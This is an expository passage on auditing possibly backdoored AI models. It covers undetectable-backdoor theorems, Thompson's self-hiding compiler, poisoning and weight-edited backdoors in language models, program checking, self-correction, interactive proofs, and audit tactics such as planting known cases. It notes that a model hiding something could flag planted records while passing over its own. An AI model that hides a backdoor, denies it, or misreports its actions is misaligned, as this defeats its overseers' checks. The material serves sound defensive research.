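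Michael Titelbaum disagrees, arguing that a person whose original reasoning was correct should keep the answer, because rationality can't require them to abandon a conclusion that it also requires. But this advice is hard to follow, since people who reasoned badly will usually think it applies to them too. An outsider who can't tell whether the reasoning was good or bad can't use it at all.

A model that follows Christensen's advice should reply that it can't rule out corruption if it learns that someone may have tampered with it. A clean model and an honest corrupted model that doesn't know about its flaw should both give this reply, so an auditor may learn little from it.

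### A compiler that hides its own flaw

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in 1984, describes software that defeats inspection in a similar way. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which the computer runs. Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.

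Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change. Compilers are programs too, and programmers usually build a new version with the old one. Whenever Thompson's compiler detected that it was translating a compiler, it inserted both changes into the result. He built this compiler once and then restored the original source code. The source code of the compiler and the login program was now clean, but every new compiler built with the old one still contained both changes.

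Reading the source code more carefully would not help. A program for inspecting machine code might not help either, because the same compiler may have produced it. An auditor who asks a suspect model to review its own training code or summarise its own test results has the same problem.

Still, the flaw is present in the machine code, where a patient reader with trustworthy tools could find it. A second compiler from an independent source can help. Thompson's trick works against people who examine only the source code, but it doesn't show that a flaw can stay hidden from someone who examines everything.

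### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

That stronger result came from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can test the classifier as much as it likes before using it.

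Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as undetectable if every efficient test gives nearly the same results on backdoored classifiers as on honestly trained ones:

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)| ≤ ε

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. The gap ε must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

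They prove two such guarantees. The first applies when the bank can only send inputs to the classifier and see the outputs. An attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, and no one without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The second applies when the bank also has all the weights and the training data. It covers particular kinds of small network, and the attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training.

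This has a direct consequence for self-reports. An auditor who asks a model whether it has a backdoor and then checks whether the answer is an admission has carried out an efficient test. It flags backdoored models at rate a and clean ones at rate f, so if the backdoor is undetectable:

|a − f| ≤ ε

An admission multiplies the odds of a backdoor by a/f, which lies between 1 − ε/f and 1 + ε/f. A denial multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − f), which lies between 1 − ε/(1 − f) and 1 + ε/(1 − f). If ε is one in a trillion and clean models falsely admit to a backdoor 2 percent of the time (f = 0.02), both ratios are within a ten-billionth of 1.

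There is one exception. The guarantee limits the difference between the rates, not their ratio. If clean models never admitted to a backdoor, an admission would be conclusive, but at most one backdoored model in a trillion would make it. The average effect of asking is therefore a better measure. If p is the prior probability of a backdoor, a yes-or-no report changes it on average by:

2p(1 − p) × |a − f|

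In the earlier example with a prior of 10 percent, a detection rate of 40 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, this is 6.8 percentage points. With an undetectable backdoor and an ε of one in a trillion, it is less than a ten-billionth of a percentage point.

Cleverer questioning doesn't help, because ten follow-up questions, or a second model that judges the tone of the answers, still make up an efficient test. Introspection doesn't help either, because whatever a model computes before it answers is part of the test. If the model could find the backdoor by examining itself, the auditor could detect the backdoor by asking. Where the second guarantee applies, probes and activation oracles also fail.

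Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the usual training method, no longer changes it. Their first kind of backdoor can use this to survive retraining, but they leave open how far the second kind can.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

The argument from undetectable backdoors to worthless self-reports needs several things to be true:

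- Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.
- The auditor doesn't have the key and has realistic limits on computing time.
- The clean models used for comparison come from the same training procedure. Otherwise, a difference in reports may have nothing to do with a backdoor.
- The level of security is high enough. The theorem describes what happens as n grows and gives no error rate for a particular model.
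- The attacker used a backdoor of this kind.

The first guarantee requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, one-way functions do not exist. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theory of computing blog Computational Complexity, advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist.

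In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long it takes to solve a standard logic problem, 3-SAT. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time for n variables and a formula of a given size grows mainly as:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The hypothesis required an exponent proportional to n. The new exponent grows only slightly more slowly, so the running time is still far above any fixed power of n. One-way functions need only that much difficulty, so the refutation does not rule them out.

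The second guarantee relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For one of the two networks they cover, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems is hard even for a quantum computer. One of the problems is to estimate the shortest distance between points in an arbitrary lattice. (For the other network, the guarantee rests on a different problem, about finding a hidden group in a random network of connections.)

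On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a much faster quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on those lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, also writes that the research does not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. The 2022 assumption is about arbitrary lattices, so it still stands.

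On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but stated that the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. An attacker who had built a backdoor on one of the weak algorithms might now be exposed. Other attackers could choose a different algorithm, because any one-way function is enough for the first guarantee.

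One kind of backdoor stays hidden without any of these assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes networks whose first layer uses fixed random weights to compress n input numbers into m. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. However much computing power a test uses, the rates at which it flags backdoored and clean networks can differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is a million and m is 100, the limit is about 0.01, or one percentage point. A model's report could still be some evidence within that limit. If clean models reported a backdoor 2 percent of the time, backdoored ones could report one 3 percent of the time, and such a report would multiply the odds of a backdoor by 1.5.

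### Do known backdoors in language models qualify?

The 2022 theorems are about classifiers. In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to language models, using a method that scrambles a program so that its workings stay hidden even from someone who has the code. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this is far from practical and that even the models without backdoors used for comparison have to contain scrambled programs. An auditor is unlikely to download a model that contains one.

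The backdoors that researchers have planted in language models don't meet the definition. Betley and colleagues' models with a trigger reported having one clearly more often than the controls did, so their backdoor was detectable in this sense. The probe for sleeper agents is another efficient test that worked, at least on prompts containing the trigger. When a backdoored model's denial is worthless, it is usually because someone trained the model to deny, not because cryptography hides the backdoor.

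*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why the most common method of planting backdoors can't give an attacker full cryptographic protection. The paper considers attackers who use only poisoned training data, as the creators of the sleeper agents did. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn from examples which inputs contain a trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model, so the backdoor wouldn't work.

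Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. The attacker's backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples, but on new lists both sides' models were about 50 percent accurate, which is no better than chance.

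This result concerns working out the trigger from examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. An auditor with only a downloaded model has no labelled examples, so Kaneko also tried generating them by searching for inputs likely to produce the known bad reply. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed more examples, and with ten it failed in most runs.

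Kaneko's limit does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly. Andis Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No one without the key could efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor. An auditor could ask such a model any number of questions and get the answers a clean model would give. Someone who read the weights might still notice a cryptographic function in them.

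## How can an untrusted system help others check it?

Cryptography can hide a backdoor in a model from every efficient test, but a user may not need to find it. Often they only need to know whether a particular answer is right, and they can sometimes check that without trusting the model. Some part of the check has to lie outside the model, though. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) points out that a verifier that checks itself could contain an error that makes it report that it is correct when it isn't.

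### Checking one answer at a time

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed this approach for ordinary software under the name program checking. A program P should solve some problem, and a simpler program C, the checker, tests P's answer to a particular input I. C may also run P on other inputs. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives two requirements:

- If P is right on every input, C accepts its answer to I, whatever I is.
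- If P is wrong on I, C almost certainly rejects the answer.

Suppose P receives two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and returns S as their product. Multiplying them again by the method taught in school would take a billion multiplications. The checker instead picks a list r of 1,000 random numbers and tests whether:

Sr = A(Br)

This takes about three million multiplications. The two sides agree for every r if S is the right product, but only for rare choices of r if S is wrong anywhere. P has to return S before the checker picks r, so an attacker can't design an error to pass the check with that r.

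The checker verifies only P's answer to the given input, as Mori and Itoh note. If P has a backdoor, its answers to inputs without the trigger still pass, because they are correct. When the trigger produces a wrong answer, the checker almost certainly rejects it, so the user avoids the wrong answer but doesn't learn that P has a backdoor.

### Getting right answers from a faulty program

A checker can reject a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. In 1990, Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some problems a user can recover the right answer from the faulty program. They called this self-correction.

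Suppose P should compute f(x) = 7x mod 101, the remainder after dividing 7x by 101. P is wrong on at most 5 percent of the 101 possible inputs, which means at most five of them, and an attacker may have chosen which. The user relies on this fact about f, with all sums taken mod 101:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To find f(20), the user picks r at random from 0 to 100. If r is 57, the user runs P on 20 + 57 = 77 and on 57. The right answers are 34 and 96, and 34 − 96 = −62, which is 39 mod 101, the correct value of f(20). The user gets this value even if the attacker made P return 0 for 20.

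Each of the two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so P has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong on it and at most a 10 percent chance of being wrong on at least one of the two. The user repeats this with a new r each time and takes the most common result. With 21 tries, the chance that this result is wrong is less than 1 in 700,000. Running P directly on 20 would give the same wrong answer every time.

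The method works because it hides the real question from P. The attacker can corrupt the answer for 20, but an input of 77 doesn't reveal that the user wants the answer for 20. If P had stored the earlier input of 57, it could subtract 57 from 77 to get 20 and shift its answer to suit the attacker. The user therefore has to run a fresh copy of P for each input. For a language model, this would mean separate conversations with no shared memory.

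The user also needs reason to believe that P is wrong on at most 5 percent of inputs. MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* describes a test that picks x and y at random and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). If the share of failures, δ, is below 1/16, P agrees with some linear function on all but 2δ of inputs, so a failure rate of 2.5 percent would be low enough. With a much higher failure rate, P can be far from linear. An example by Coppersmith in the course notes passes seven tests in nine but differs from even the closest linear function on two thirds of inputs.

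A program that computed 8x mod 101 would pass this test every time, because 8x is linear too. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a second test that compares P's outputs on neighbouring inputs. For this f, P(z + 1) should equal P(z) + 7. The user must get the 7 from knowing f, because it can't be learned from the consistency of P's answers. Similarly, the consistency of a model's answers about itself can't show that they are true.

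### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) apply self-correction to machine-learning models that may contain undetectable backdoors. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

In one of their cases, the right output is close to a linear function of n input numbers. To find the output for an input x, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x, chosen so that each point alone is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted region. The defender runs the model on both points and extends the line through the two outputs to estimate the output at x. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The number of runs doesn't grow with n, but small errors in the model's outputs grow by a factor of about n.

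Drawing points from the whole region avoids a weakness in the more obvious defence, which is to run the model on inputs very close to x and combine the results. An attacker who has picked x in advance can corrupt all those inputs with hardly any effect on the model's average accuracy.

The method requires only that the model have good average accuracy, which the defender can measure, and that the right answers follow a suitable pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the answers have no pattern at all, repairing a model this way is no easier than training a new one. This defence doesn't yet extend to chatbots because there is no known formula for combining a language model's replies to random requests into the right reply to a particular one.

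### Proofs that hold against any prover

Program checking grew out of interactive proofs, in which a prover answers a verifier's questions to try to convince it that a claim is true. Suppose one person claims they can taste the difference between two colas, and another doubts it. The doubter secretly flips a coin to decide which cola to pour, and the taster says which one it is. Someone who can't taste the difference has a one in two chance of being right each time, and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The test would show nothing if the taster knew the coin flips, because they could then answer correctly without tasting any difference.

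An interactive proof has two properties. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above some small number s. This holds even for provers that have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier works.

Self-reports lack this kind of guarantee. An auditor can measure how often models known to be corrupted admit it, but the suspect may behave differently from those models. The limit s applies however the suspect behaves, because the proof of soundness makes no assumptions about the prover.

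Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small language models to act as provers for their own answers. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 252 and 198, the model should answer 18 and add the numbers 4 and −5 as proof. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that:

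4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. A wrong answer never passes, so s is zero here.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
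| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A valid proof shows that an answer is correct, but a missing proof is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The model in the second row failed to prove 39.7 percent of its answers, and about 97 percent of those were correct.

Amit and colleagues wrote their verifier by hand and describe it as the anchor of trust. Soundness may fail if another language model replaces it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject valid arguments or miss flawed ones. The paper therefore claims no formal soundness and measures how well the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Without a soundness guarantee, an auditor who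 uses such a verifier again has to estimate error rates.

Mathematicians can already check proofs from a model they don't trust. As Amit and colleagues note, researchers have trained models to write proofs in formal languages such as Lean. A program checks every step of such a proof against fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. People do have to trust the program and make sure that the formal statement it checked is the theorem they had in mind.

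### Comparing a program with its source

A second, independent program can also expose the kind of compiler that Ken Thompson described, which inserts a hidden flaw into every new version of itself. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a method for this. Let A be the suspect compiler, in machine code, and let T be another compiler from an independent source. The method has three steps:

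1. Use T to translate A's source code. Call the result X.
2. Use X to translate the same source code again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A may look different because different compilers produced them. But if both follow the same source code, they should behave the same way and produce identical results when they translate it. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes and T doesn't, Y will lack them and the comparison will fail. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC.

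According to Wheeler, A corresponds to its source code if Y and A match and certain assumptions hold. Someone still has to read the source code to find out whether it is harmless. T may have flaws of its own, as long as they don't reproduce the hidden changes in A.

The closest thing a language model has to source code is its training program and data, and retraining rarely produces the same weights. Feng and colleagues' puzzle-solving models all had the same training but differed widely in how often they admitted failure, so a difference between two models is not a sign of tampering. Even identical weights would show only that the model came from that data, and the data could be poisoned.

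Hardware attestation also identifies a file without showing that it is safe. A chip calculates a fingerprint of the weights and software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip can then check that the model in use is the one the auditor examined. This prevents an operator from showing the auditor a clean model and deploying another one. But if the model already had a backdoor when the auditor recorded the fingerprint, the same model will still pass every later fingerprint check.

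Cryptographic proofs can supply similar facts. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes a "proof of learning", which certifies that a model was trained on specified data with specified settings, from a "proof of inference", which certifies that an output came from a given model. Both proofs could be valid for a backdoored model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) observes that research on verifiable machine learning has focused on such proofs of computation and has seldom offered statistical guarantees about the models themselves.

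### What would a clean model have to prove?

These methods can confirm some of the things a model might report about itself:

| The model's claim | How to check it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The token 'pls' makes me pass harmful messages" | Send messages with and without it | Whether there are other triggers |
| "I sent the user's location to an outside address" | Look at the email server's records | What the model did outside those records |
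| "This reply came from the weights you audited" | Use attestation or a proof of inference | Whether the weights are good |
| "I have no hidden aims" | No agreed method | – |

Unlike the other claims, the last one has never been stated precisely. Amit and colleagues had to define a correct answer before they could define a proof that an answer is correct, and nobody has defined "uncorrupted" in that way. Its meaning depends on what developers and users intend, and they seldom write their intentions down in full.

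Each obvious way to define a "clean" model precisely leaves something out. For example, a clean model could be one that misbehaves on fewer than one in a million ordinary messages. An auditor could support the claim that a model is clean in this sense by testing it on three million random messages and finding no failures. But a model with a backdoor whose trigger appears once in a billion messages also meets this definition, so it could truthfully claim to be clean.

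A stricter definition would require that no input produces a forbidden reply. In principle, interactive proofs could cover this, because they exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and a computer could settle this one by trying the inputs one after another. But the prover might need an impossible amount of time, and someone would first have to write a rule that classifies every possible reply. Most ordinary models would also fail to meet this definition, because people can jailbreak them.

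In their work on removing backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues count a repaired model as clean if it is practically the same as one drawn from a source that the attacker can't influence, such as an honest training run. This definition doesn't describe good behaviour. It is the most useful of these definitions against an attacker, because it rules out any choice the attacker made. It doesn't help with accidental corruption, because if honest training itself tends to produce a hidden aim, a model with that aim would count as clean.

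### Partial substitutes

An auditor who has no definition to check against can still borrow parts of these methods, such as hiding the real question. Suppose the auditor suspects that a model favours people who work for a certain company. They could take 200 requests, attach a randomly chosen employer to each, send them in separate conversations and compare the replies. No single conversation would reveal what the auditor was comparing. Fresh random choices also stop an attacker from training the model to give the right replies to a known list of questions.

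This hiding is weaker than in the arithmetic example, where each input reveals nothing about the real question. Here, a request may still look like a test, and the hiding works only for features the auditor thought to vary.

Another substitute is to compare the suspect with independently trained models. Warmbrand warns against testing one program with another, because both may contain the same mistake. Suppose two filters each let through 5 percent of harmful messages. If their errors are unrelated, 0.25 percent of harmful messages get past both. If half of each filter's errors come from the same poisoned data, at least 2.5 percent get past both, ten times as many. Models from different companies may share a lot of public training text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The auditor can investigate a disagreement, though clean models disagree too.

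An auditor can also plant known cases among the unknown ones. Suppose a company asks a model to review 10,000 records of its own past actions and flag any actions that no one authorised. The auditor first adds 40 invented records of unauthorised actions. If the model flags 30 of them, its detection rate is about 75 percent, although with only 40 cases the true rate could be from 60 to 86 percent. If it also flags 6 real unauthorised actions, there are probably about 8 in total.

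The estimate depends on the model treating real and planted records alike. A model that was hiding something could flag the planted records and pass over its own, but only if it could tell them apart, and models have been poor at recognising their own writing. Real records may contain other clues, though, such as file names and times, which the auditor would have to copy convincingly. The auditor can also plant only the kinds of wrongdoing they have thought of, so a high detection rate for those is weak evidence that the model would reveal an aim nobody has thought of.
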